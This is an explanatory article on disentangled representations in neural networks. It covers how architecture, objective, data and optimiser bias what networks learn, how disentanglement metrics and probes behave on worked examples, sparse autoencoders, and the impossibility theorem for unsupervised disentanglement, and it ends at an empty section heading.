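# Architectural inductive biases and disentangled representations in neural networks

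## What are disentangled representations and architectural inductive biases?

A disentangled representation encodes the separate causes of variation in the data in different parts of a neural network's activity. For example, if an object's colour and position vary across a set of pictures, one part of the activity changes with the colour and another changes with the position. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system more likely to reach one solution than others that fit the training data equally well. An architectural inductive bias comes from how the network is built, meaning which units feed into which and what operation each performs.

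In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) found that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, disentangle more readily than recurrent networks. They suggest that disentanglement helps explain why artificial networks often learn concepts that people can interpret. How much can be concluded from such a finding depends on what "disentangled" means and on what else differed between the networks.

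### Factors, activations and directions

Suppose that every picture shows one disc on a plain background, and that two numbers determine the picture, the disc's colour $c$, on a scale from blue to red, and its horizontal position $p$. These numbers are latent factors, which are hidden variables that help to generate the data. The network receives only the pixels, and each layer turns them into a list of activations, one number for each neuron. This list is the network's representation of the picture at that layer, and it is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If a change of colour always shifts that point in the same direction, that direction is the colour direction.

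A layer with just two neurons, with activations $z_1$ and $z_2$, is enough to show how codes for the same two factors can differ.

| Activations $(z_1, z_2)$ | How to recover the colour | Highest grade for the code |
|---|---|---|
| $(cp,\ p)$ | $z_1 / z_2$, if $p$ is never zero | none |
| $(c+p,\ p)$ | $z_1 - z_2$ | linearly decodable |
| $\left(\frac{c-p}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{c+p}{\sqrt2}\right)$ | $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt2$ | orthogonal |
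| $(c,\ p)$ | $z_1$ | axis-aligned |

A later neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot recover the colour from $(cp, p)$, which requires division. A factor $c$ is linearly decodable from a code $z$ when there are fixed weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that $c = w \cdot z + b$ for every picture. Both factors are linearly decodable from $(c+p, p)$. But its colour direction, $(1,0)$, and its position direction, $(1,1)$, are only 45 degrees apart, so the colour readout $z_1 - z_2$ amplifies independent noise in the two neurons by a factor of $\sqrt2$. An orthogonal code avoids this amplification because its directions are perpendicular. An axis-aligned code also gives each factor its own neuron.

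Some factors need more than one direction. Hue, for example, is circular, so a network may represent it as a ring in a plane. The orthogonality requirement then applies to subspaces, so the plane for hue should be perpendicular to the subspace that represents position.

Linear decodability is also easier to achieve than the small example suggests. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, consider a population of neurons that responds to each experimental condition with a random pattern. Given enough neurons, a linear decoder can separate any group of conditions from the rest, but a decoder fitted on only some of the conditions performs at chance on the others. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, give a similar example with berries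 that differ in colour and shape. If each neuron responds to one combination, such as red and round, a classifier can tell red from blue among the round berries and still fail on the long ones. A successful linear readout therefore means much more when it also works on combinations that were not used to fit it.

### One word for several properties

Researchers use "disentangled" for both stronger and weaker requirements. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) noted disagreement about what counts as a factor, whether a factor may occupy several dimensions, and whether the code has to line up with particular axes. They based their definition on transformations. In a grid world with a single object, for example, moving the object doesn't change its colour, and recolouring it doesn't change its position. A representation of this world is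 disentangled if it splits into subspaces that each respond to only one kind of transformation. The definition allows any rotation of the axes. It also doesn't require the transformations to act linearly on the representation, though Higgins and colleagues separately define a "linear disentangled representation" that does.

Under this definition, some factors cannot be disentangled even in principle. For example, the rotations of a solid object about its three axes belong in a single subspace because they affect one another. A quarter turn about one axis and then another leaves the object in a different orientation from the same two turns in the opposite order.

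Four years after this proposal, Liu, Sanchez and colleagues (2022) still found no widely accepted definition of disentanglement in *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain*. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) requires axis alignment, meaning that each factor has its own latent coordinate, whereas *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) allows one component of a representation to capture a restricted group of factors.

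Neuroscientists call a linear and roughly orthogonal code "abstract", which Johnston and Fusi treat as equivalent to "disentangled" in machine learning. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, use "disentangled" only for variables that lie along orthogonal directions, and call a code "aligned" when different groups of neurons carry different variables. Vafidis and colleagues adapt these definitions slightly inconsistently. In their appendix, an abstract representation is both linear and approximately orthogonal, but in their main theorem linear decodability is enough, and orthogonality is a further result that follows under stronger conditions.

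Which of two codes scores better can depend on the grade of disentanglement being measured. In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) compare codes for circles that vary in size and shade. One code is orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes, and standard metrics rate it as completely entangled. The same metrics give a higher score to a skewed code that lies closer to the axes, even though it leaves out the largest light circles and the smallest dark ones. Across six benchmark datasets, they also found that orthogonality predicted performance on later tasks better than the usual disentanglement scores did. The case for axis alignment rests mainly on human convenience. *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) states that alignment helps people to interpret a code, but that a linear readout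 works equally well after any rotation.

### What the networks compute

In a feedforward network, each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and passes them through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A convolutional network is a feedforward network that applies the same small set of weights at every location in an image.

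A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, its state, from each step to the next. In the basic form, the state after input $x_t$ is

$$z_t = \phi(W_{\text{rec}}\, z_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}\, x_t + b),$$

where training sets the two weight matrices and the vector $b$, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Whatever the network retains about earlier inputs has to fit into $z_t$, which makes the state the obvious place to look for latent factors. The recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues are mostly "leaky" ones, in which activity decays over time as the voltage of a biological neuron does. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds gates, which regulate how much of the old state survives and how much new input enters.

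A transformer has no such bottleneck, because it keeps a vector for every position in the sequence. The usual way of describing it goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and centres on the residual stream, the running vector at each position. In a language model, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, the stream starts as an encoding of a token (a word or piece of a word) together with its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions: a head scores how well each of those positions matches the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors in those proportions. A feedforward block then processes each position separately. After $\ell$ layers the vector is

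$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right),$$

with $a^{(k)}$ for the combined output of the heads in layer $k$ and $m^{(k)}$ for that of the feedforward block. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) uses this sum to argue that the stream is the only channel through which the components communicate. A final linear map turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

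This construction gives some reason to expect a transformer to represent factors in separate subspaces. Heads and feedforward neurons read from the residual stream and add to it through fixed linear maps. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), one component can influence a later one exactly when the subspaces it writes to align with those the later one reads from. A factor with its own subspace could therefore reach the components that use it without disturbing the rest. But this shows only that a transformer could make good use of a disentangled code, and training might still produce a different one.

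An autoencoder consists of two networks with a narrow passage between them. The encoder maps an input $x$ to a short vector $z$, the decoder maps $z$ back to an approximation of $x$, and training reduces the difference between the two. So far nothing determines which coordinate of $z$ holds which factor. In a variational autoencoder the encoder produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ instead of a single vector, and training maximises

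$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed one, $p(z)$, in which the coordinates are usually independent. The standard model has $\beta = 1$, and larger values push the coordinates more strongly towards independence. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder for a different purpose, to rewrite the activations of another network as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

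### Four sources of inductive bias

*Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the training examples. Disentanglement depends on such a bias because, as Liu and colleagues explain, infinitely many models with different factors can fit the same unlabelled data. In a neural network, this bias can come from the architecture, the training objective, the data or the optimiser.

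The architecture makes some functions easy to express and others hard. Convolution, for instance, builds in the assumption that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears. The objective determines which factors the network needs. A network that only has to name the disc's colour can discard its position. The data determine whether the factors vary independently. If every red disc sits on the left, a network can treat colour and position as one factor and make no errors in training. Some definitions of inductive bias exclude the data, including the one in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which still counts the format in which the data reach the network. The distinction matters little when comparing architectures, because a difference in training data can produce a difference in representation under either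 definition.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training, affects which solution the network reaches. Researchers have often considered only its effect on speed. The team trained a network with one hidden layer on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset in succession. From identical starting weights, an optimiser called Shampoo produced a lower-dimensional representation than either plain gradient descent or the widely used AdamW. They attribute this to ordinary gradient descent estimating the effect of each weight separately, which makes it overshoot and spread the representation over more dimensions than it needs. Shampoo partly accounts for how weights interact. The result shows that architecture and data alone do not determine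 the representation, although Pascanu and colleagues compare their examples to thought experiments, and a low-dimensional representation need not be disentangled.

Starting weights also affect how well a network learns. Bencomo and colleagues applied meta-learning, which searches for initial weights and step sizes that let a network learn new tasks quickly, to four architectures. When the networks had to learn a rule about coloured shapes from five examples, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73% with random starting weights, depending on the architecture and input format, and from 82% to 86% after meta-learning. A large gap between architectures remained in modular arithmetic with numbers presented as images. Given twenty examples, the meta-trained transformers had about seven times the error of the LSTMs, even on the kinds of problem included in meta-training.

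Because many influences shape what a network learns, it is easy to credit the wrong one. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks in which architecture alone accounts for the tendency to fit data with simple functions, which many researchers had attributed to stochastic gradient descent. Researchers can also wrongly credit architecture. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026) compared vision models by how closely their representations of quadrilaterals matched human judgements. Transformers had a modest advantage over convolutional networks. But transformers are the newer design, and when the comparison included only a modern family of convolutional networks alongside them, architecture was no longer a significant predictor ($p = 0.17$). The size of the training dataset mattered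 far more. The non-significant result, from a smaller set of models, does not prove that the architectures are equivalent, but it removes most of the support for crediting the transformer design.

A claim about architecture therefore needs networks that share their objective, data and optimiser. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) approximates this by selecting, from 162 existing models, 64 that learned the same image-classification task on the same dataset, and comparing architectures within that group. Training new networks gives more control, but the optimiser's settings can still be either shared or tuned separately. Vafidis and colleagues use the same settings for every architecture, which may suit one architecture better than another. Pascanu and colleagues tune the settings for each method, which avoids putting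 any method at a disadvantage but means that more than one thing differs between them.

### Two senses of "autoregressive"

In most writing on language models, an autoregressive model is one trained to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) uses the term in this way for transformers that predict the next token. Such a model assigns a sequence the probability

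$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Vafidis and colleagues use "autoregressive" more loosely, for any architecture that can update its representation as further inputs arrive. Their recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers all qualify, but none of them learns to predict its next input. Each receives a series of noisy measurements of the same hidden point and has to answer several yes-or-no questions about where that point lies. The transformer has the same design as the language model GPT-2, but it receives continuous measurements instead of words and, like the other networks, learns from the correct answers to those questions.

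The looser sense describes an architecture without the objective that the usual sense includes. A result about networks that update step by step may therefore not apply to language models, which have a different objective. Vafidis and colleagues nonetheless extend their result this way when they suggest that the transformer's ability to disentangle might explain its "unique world understanding abilities".

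### The questions at stake

One question is whether architecture favours disentangled representations when the objective, the data and the optimiser are the same. The answer depends on the test for disentanglement, since a network may pass the test for one grade of it and fail the test for another. Another question is whether disentanglement, where it occurs, explains why networks so often learn concepts that people recognise. It might not, because a network could separate factors that nobody has named, or represent a familiar concept in a code that mixes it with others.

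## How is disentanglement measured?

When researchers generate the data themselves, they know the value of every latent factor and can compare it with a network's activations. Some measures test whether single neurons encode single factors. Others test only whether the factors can be decoded linearly or are encoded along perpendicular directions, so rotating the representation doesn't change their results.

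Three codes for the disc's colour $c$ and position $p$ show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose $c$ and $p$ vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, with no noise.

- The aligned code is $(c,\ p)$.
- The rotated code is the aligned code turned by 45 degrees, $\left(\frac{c-p}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{c+p}{\sqrt2}\right)$.
- The skewed code is $(c,\ c+0.5p)$.

The aligned and rotated codes are the axis-aligned and orthogonal examples from the previous section, and in the skewed code, $c=z_1$ and $p=2(z_2-z_1)$. Both factors are linear functions of the activations in all three codes. A linear probe, which is a linear regression from the activations to a factor, therefore reaches an $R^2$ of 1 in every case, meaning that its predictions account for all of the factor's variance.

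### Scores that depend on the neuron axes

The β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with $\beta$ above 1, was introduced with a disentanglement score. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) compute it by choosing a factor, such as colour, and drawing 64 pairs of pictures that all share one colour and vary freely in everything else. For each neuron, they average the absolute difference in activation within the pairs. This average is zero for a neuron that carries only colour. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy on new batches is the score.

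The paper that introduced FactorVAE, a variant that penalises dependence between the latent coordinates, proposed a similar score that replaces the linear classifier with a majority vote. The experimenter draws a batch of 64 pictures that share the same value of one factor, divides each neuron's variance in the batch by its variance in the whole dataset, and notes which neuron has the lowest ratio. After many batches, the experimenter matches each neuron to the factor that was most often the shared one when that neuron had the lowest ratio. The score is the fraction of new batches in which the neuron with the lowest ratio is matched to the factor the pictures share.

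The rotated code gets only 0.5 on both scores, which is chance for two factors. Whichever factor is fixed, both neurons vary equally with the other, so the two cases can't be told apart. The skewed code gets a perfect 1 on both, even though its second neuron varies with both factors. Neither score requires a neuron to stay constant, and when the position is fixed, the second neuron varies less, relative to its usual range, than the first does. A code rotated by 30 degrees instead of 45 would also get 1 on both, though each neuron would still mix colour and position.

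Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, found a similar reversal when they scored codes they had written down directly, without training a network. A rotated code got 0.96 on the β-VAE score but 0.34 on the FactorVAE score, barely above the 0.33 of a constant code, which contains no information. A code with nonlinear mixing got 0.83 on the FactorVAE score, even though a linear map could recover the factors from it only imperfectly.

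The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no fixed factors. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, and entropy, $H$, measures how much uncertainty there is to begin with. For each factor $v_j$, the experimenter finds the neurons with the highest and second-highest mutual information, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$, and averages the normalised gap over all $M$ factors:

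$$\text{MIG}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{I(z_{(1)};v_j)-I(z_{(2)};v_j)}{H(v_j)}.$$

Researchers estimate these quantities by sorting each activation into 20 bins. The rotated code scores exactly 0 because both neurons carry the same amount of information about each factor. The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) uses the same kind of gap, but between the errors from predicting a factor with one neuron at a time.

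DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which are three separate scores. The experimenter trains a model to predict each factor from all the neurons and reads off how important each neuron was to the prediction. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), a recent example of the method, uses an ensemble of decision trees for this, with 10,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. If $R_{ij}$ is the importance of neuron $i$ for factor $j$, then

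$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{j'}R_{ij'}},\qquad D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{M}P_{ij}\log_M P_{ij},\qquad \text{disentanglement}=\sum_i\rho_i D_i,$$

where $\rho_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of the total importance. $D_i$ is 1 for a neuron that helps to predict only one factor and 0 for a neuron that is equally important for all of them. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction and is highest when each factor depends on a single neuron. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. The code $(c, c, p)$ is perfectly disentangled but incomplete, because two neurons carry the colour.

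| Score | Aligned code | Rotated code | Skewed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| Mutual information gap | 1 | 0 | about 0.4 |
| DCI disentanglement, with the weights of a linear decoder as importances | 1 | 0 | about 0.45 |
| DCI informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every score in the table except informativeness ranks the skewed code above the rotated one, as in the comparison by Geyer and colleagues. As a possible remedy, *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) proposes estimating the latent directions first, projecting the code onto them, and then computing the MIG or the FactorVAE score. If the directions come from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, this works only when the factors differ in variance.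 In the rotated code the factors have equal variance, so principal component analysis cannot identify which pair of perpendicular directions matches them.

### How far the scores agree

Locatello and colleagues computed seven scores for more than 14,000 variational autoencoders and their variants on eight image datasets. Most of the scores correlated strongly on three of the datasets and mildly on the others. The main exception was modularity, which measures whether each neuron has mutual information with only one factor. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated especially strongly with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

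The metrics could still rank individual models differently. Of two networks that looked about equally disentangled, one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other had 0.33 and 0.94. Locatello and colleagues attribute part of this to the MIG and SAP measuring completeness, which does not penalise a neuron for carrying several factors. The results also depend on how importance is estimated. For one network, the most entangled factors were object colour and object size when estimated with decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour when estimated with mutual information.

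The choice of score can change which method appears to be best. When Locatello and colleagues chose training settings by one score and judged them by the same score on the same dataset, with a new random seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 82% of the time. This fell to 62% when they judged the settings by a different score. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), on a dataset of 3D shapes, one model has the best DCI and FactorVAE scores, while another has the best MIG and SAP scores.

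*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) concludes that existing scores are not guaranteed to be high for disentangled codes or low for entangled ones. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) finds that predictor-based scores, such as DCI, are the most dependable when researchers set them up carefully. It recommends measuring each property of disentanglement separately.

Scores can also depend on the size of the network. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics on artificial codes with exactly known properties. For a linearly entangled code, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 neurons per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Architectures whose layers differ in width could therefore get different DCI scores even if their representations are equally disentangled.

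Another common metric, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each factor with one neuron and averages the correlations. It gave 0.83 for pure noise when there were half as many neurons as samples, because with so many candidates some neuron will match a factor by chance. Researchers who test a language model with 4,096 activations on a few hundred examples have far more neurons than samples, so they run a high risk of the same error. The MCC also approaches 1 for an entangled code as the factors become strongly correlated. $R^2$ was the most reliable metric in these tests, but it cannot distinguish an axis-aligned code from a linear mixture. It is therefore suitable for measuring the first grade of disentanglement, linear decodability, but not the third.

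### Probes on unseen combinations, and angles

A network may separate factors well without giving any factor its own neuron. Vafidis and colleagues found that individual neurons in their networks responded to both factors, and they argue that axis-aligned scores would miss the disentanglement in such networks. They instead use linear probes and test them on unseen factor combinations. With two factors, they divide the plane of possible values into four quadrants, fit the probe on three and test it on the fourth. They do this five times for each test quadrant in each of five networks, which gives 100 values of $R^2$.

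These values cannot reach 1 because the networks receive noisy measurements. Even a perfect average of $t$ measurements leaves an error, which limits $R^2$ to $1-0.48/t$ in this experiment. After 20 measurements the limit is about 0.98, so a probe that reaches 0.96 has recovered nearly all the available information.

Neuroscientists often work with a few discrete conditions instead of continuous factors, and Bernardi and colleagues introduced two measures for this case. Cross-condition generalisation performance is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training, such as the long berries in Johnston and Fusi's example, averaged over all choices of which conditions to leave out. The parallelism score requires no classifier. For the disc, it is the average cosine of the angles between the steps in activity from blue to red at different positions, so it is 1 if changing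 the colour always moves the activity in the same direction.

Parallel steps do not ensure generalisation, because the cosine does not depend on where a step starts or how long it is. In the code $(cp, p)$, for example, let colour $c$ and position $p$ each take the values 1 and 2. The two colours are at $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ at position 1, and at $(2,2)$ and $(4,2)$ at position 2, so the colour steps are parallel. But a colour classifier trained at position 1 with its boundary at $z_1=1.5$ assigns both points at position 2 to the second colour, and so performs at chance there.

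Generalisation does not ensure orthogonality either. Without noise, a linear probe fitted to the skewed code works perfectly on unseen combinations. To test for orthogonality, Vafidis and colleagues measure the angles between decoders, the weight vectors that the probes use to read out each factor. They repeat the fits many times because small errors in a fit shift the angle away from 90 degrees.

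The angle between two decoders can differ from the angle between the directions in which the network encodes the factors. In the skewed code, a change of colour moves the activations along $(1,1)$ and a change of position moves them along $(0,0.5)$. These encoding directions are 45 degrees apart. The decoders are $(1,0)$ for colour and $(-2,2)$ for position, and the angle between them is

$$\arccos\frac{(1,0)\cdot(-2,2)}{1\cdot 2\sqrt2}=\arccos\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=135^\circ.$$

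The angle between the decoders can differ from the angle between the encoding directions because each decoder has to cancel out the other factor. The position decoder must be perpendicular to the colour's encoding direction, and the colour decoder to the position's. With two neurons and two factors, the two angles always add up to 180 degrees, so they are equal only at 90. Decoders 135 degrees apart and encoding directions 45 degrees apart can therefore describe the same code.

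The 45-degree angle amplifies independent noise by $\sqrt2$, as in the code $(c+p,\ p)$. The weak position signal doubles this amplification in the position readout, to about 2.8.

In large networks, activity usually fills only part of the available space. Changing a decoder's weight on a neuron that is always silent, for example, changes the decoder's angle to other decoders without affecting its predictions. Fitting methods that prefer small weights avoid this problem by setting such weights to zero.

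### Comparing subspaces

When a factor occupies several dimensions, the angle between two lines is not enough to measure disentanglement. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) find each factor's subspace by varying that factor while holding the others fixed. They subtract the mean activation for each fixed setting to remove the other factors' contribution, then pool the results over many settings and apply principal component analysis. The leading components span the factor's subspace.

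To count the dimensions in use, they take the smallest number of components that together hold 95% of the variance. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along the components, this is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j}\ge 0.95.$$

The number of dimensions a representation uses can distinguish a factored representation, which tracks each factor in its own subspace, from a joint representation, which tracks every combination of the factors' values. In Shai and colleagues' experiments with five independent factors, a factored representation needs 10 dimensions and a full joint representation needs 242.

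Shai and colleagues also test for orthogonality by counting dimensions. If the counts for each factor add up to more than the count for all the varied data together, the subspaces must share directions. Equality shows only that the subspaces have no direction in common, though Shai and colleagues treat it as a sign that they are orthogonal. In the skewed code, each factor takes up one dimension and the two together take up two, so the counts match even though the directions are 45 degrees apart. This match also depends on the threshold, because the leading component holds 94.8% of the variance. A threshold of 95% therefore gives two dimensions, while a threshold of 90% would give one.

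Their other test, the overlap between subspaces, does detect the skew. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span subspaces $A$ and $B$, then

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\left\|Q_A^{\top}Q_B\right\|_F^2,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace and the double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. For two lines it is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which gives 0 for the aligned and rotated codes and 0.5 for the skewed one.

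A low overlap between subspaces is meaningful only relative to a baseline, because random subspaces of a large space are almost orthogonal. For example, two random planes in a 120-dimensional residual stream have an expected overlap of 1/60. Shai and colleagues compare their trained transformers with untrained ones, in which the factor subspaces overlap substantially, so high dimension alone does not explain the low overlap after training.

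Experimenters can vary one factor at a time only when they can hold the others fixed. For factors that influence one another, Shai and colleagues fit a single linear regression that predicts all the factors, and use the subspaces that its weights span. These are subspaces of decoders, so with three or more factors their overlaps may differ from the overlaps between the encoding directions.

### Interventions when the factors are unknown

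Nobody has a complete list of the latent factors behind ordinary text. Researchers can still choose an attribute, label examples of it and train a probe, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by intervening on its activations. The RAVEL benchmark, for example, does this with facts about entities such as cities. Suppose a researcher has found a subspace that seems to hold a city's continent. While the model processes a sentence about Paris, the researcher replaces the contents of that subspace with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Asia but still answer that its people speak French. The benchmark's score combines how often the chosen attribute changes with how often the other attributes stay the same, so a subspace fails if replacing its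 contents changes every attribute or none. Researchers can also perturb a network's weights to test how it builds its output.

Interventions of this kind test disentanglement more directly than a probe does, but only for attributes that somebody thought to include. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find the features without labels. It rests on the hypothesis of superposition, according to which networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are not exactly orthogonal. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) describes it, the usual design has a single hidden layer many times wider than the activation vector $x$. In a basic version,

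$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d h+b_d,$$

and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i h_i.$$

The first term makes the output $\hat x$ resemble the input. The second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero, so each input activates only a few. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the dictionary, and the researcher reads the texts that activate it to work out what it might represent.

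It is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is right when the true factors are unknown. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare it with a dictionary built from labelled concepts on a specific task. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines match fully trained sparse autoencoders on all the standard evaluation metrics for a language model's activations, so a good result on those metrics is weak evidence of a meaningful dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, also question whether the method yields a unique and complete list of basic features.

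### Factored and composed features

Even if a sparse autoencoder's dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly, it may not show whether the model represents factors separately. The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers use colour and shape independently, so the model's features are two directions for colour and two for shape. A dictionary of these four features needs two active elements for each object, whereas a dictionary with one element for each combination of colour and shape needs only one. Because training favours fewer active elements, the sparse autoencoder learns the combinations, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't separate colour from shape.

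Sparse autoencoders sometimes favour factored features over composed ones. Suppose each of two factors has nine dictionary elements, of which three are active at a time on average. The factored dictionary has 18 elements, with six active for a typical input. The composed dictionary needs one element for every pair, so it has 81, with nine active. The factored dictionary is sparser, so a well-tuned sparse autoencoder will learn it. In general, if $k_1$ and $k_2$ elements are active in the two factors, the factored dictionary uses $k_1+k_2$ at a time and the composed one uses $k_1k_2$. For whole numbers, the composed dictionary is sparser only when one factor has a single active element.

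So the statistics of the activations determine which dictionary the sparse autoencoder finds, regardless of which features the model's later layers use. In the case with 18 and 81 elements, the later layers might still use the 81 composed features because those make some computation easier. Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer cannot show whether the later layers use the 18 features or the 81 composed ones.

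In the discussion of *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a reader objected that one could in principle tell from the activations alone that the space splits into a colour part and a shape part. The reply accepted this, but pointed out that finding such a structure doesn't show that the model uses it. It also conceded that the argument is not a conclusive case against studying activations. The post's suggested remedies all use more of the network, for instance by decomposing several layers together, with a penalty on the number of connections between their features, or by decomposing the weights.

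## Why is an inductive bias needed, and which generative architectures supply one?

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than reconstruction quality. The same problem arises when a network learns latent factors from unlabelled images, because entangled solutions can fit the images as well as disentangled ones.

### The impossibility theorem

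Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove this for independent factors. Let $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ be two or more factors whose joint density is the product of their separate densities. The theorem states that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

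$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

almost everywhere. Every coordinate of $f(z)$ therefore changes with every factor. The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by the probability that the factor is no larger than that value. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function to each, which gives independent standard Gaussian variables.
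3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, such as a rotation by 45 degrees. Independent standard Gaussians look the same from every direction, so the result is again a set of independent standard Gaussians.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1 in each coordinate, which restores the original distributions.

Only step 3, the rotation, mixes the coordinates, and it mixes all of them. Suppose the disc's colour $c$ and position $p$ are uniform between −1 and 1, as before. The point $(0.5,\ 0)$ becomes $(0.75,\ 0.5)$, then $(0.67,\ 0)$, then $(0.48,\ 0.48)$ after the rotation, and finally $(0.37,\ 0.37)$. The point $(-0.5,\ 0)$ ends at $(-0.37,\ -0.37)$, so changing only the colour moves both coordinates. The coordinates stay independent because the rotation is applied to Gaussians. Rotating the original square of values would have produced a tilted square, whose coordinates are not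 independent.

Suppose a decoder $D$ turns $z$ into a picture. A second decoder that applies $f^{-1}$ and then $D$ turns $f(z)$ into the same picture. Both models have independent latent variables with the same distribution, and they produce the same pictures equally often. A method that uses only the pictures cannot distinguish the models, so the code it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained a similar result in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture of them.

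The entanglement in the theorem is a failure of axis alignment, and a code with this failure can still nearly satisfy the weaker grades of disentanglement. In the disc example, a linear probe on the mixed coordinates recovers each factor with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. If the factors were standard Gaussians, $f$ would be a rotation by a fixed angle and the code would stay orthogonal. But the weaker grades are not guaranteed. A rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the origin also preserves the Gaussian distribution, and if the angle changes quickly enough with distance, the probe's $R^2$ falls almost to zero.

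Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement therefore needs both a model biased toward one kind of solution and data structured so that this solution is the right one. The theorem does not cover networks that learn from labels about the factors, like those of Vafidis and colleagues, because the labels can distinguish between the two models.

### A study of more than 12,000 models

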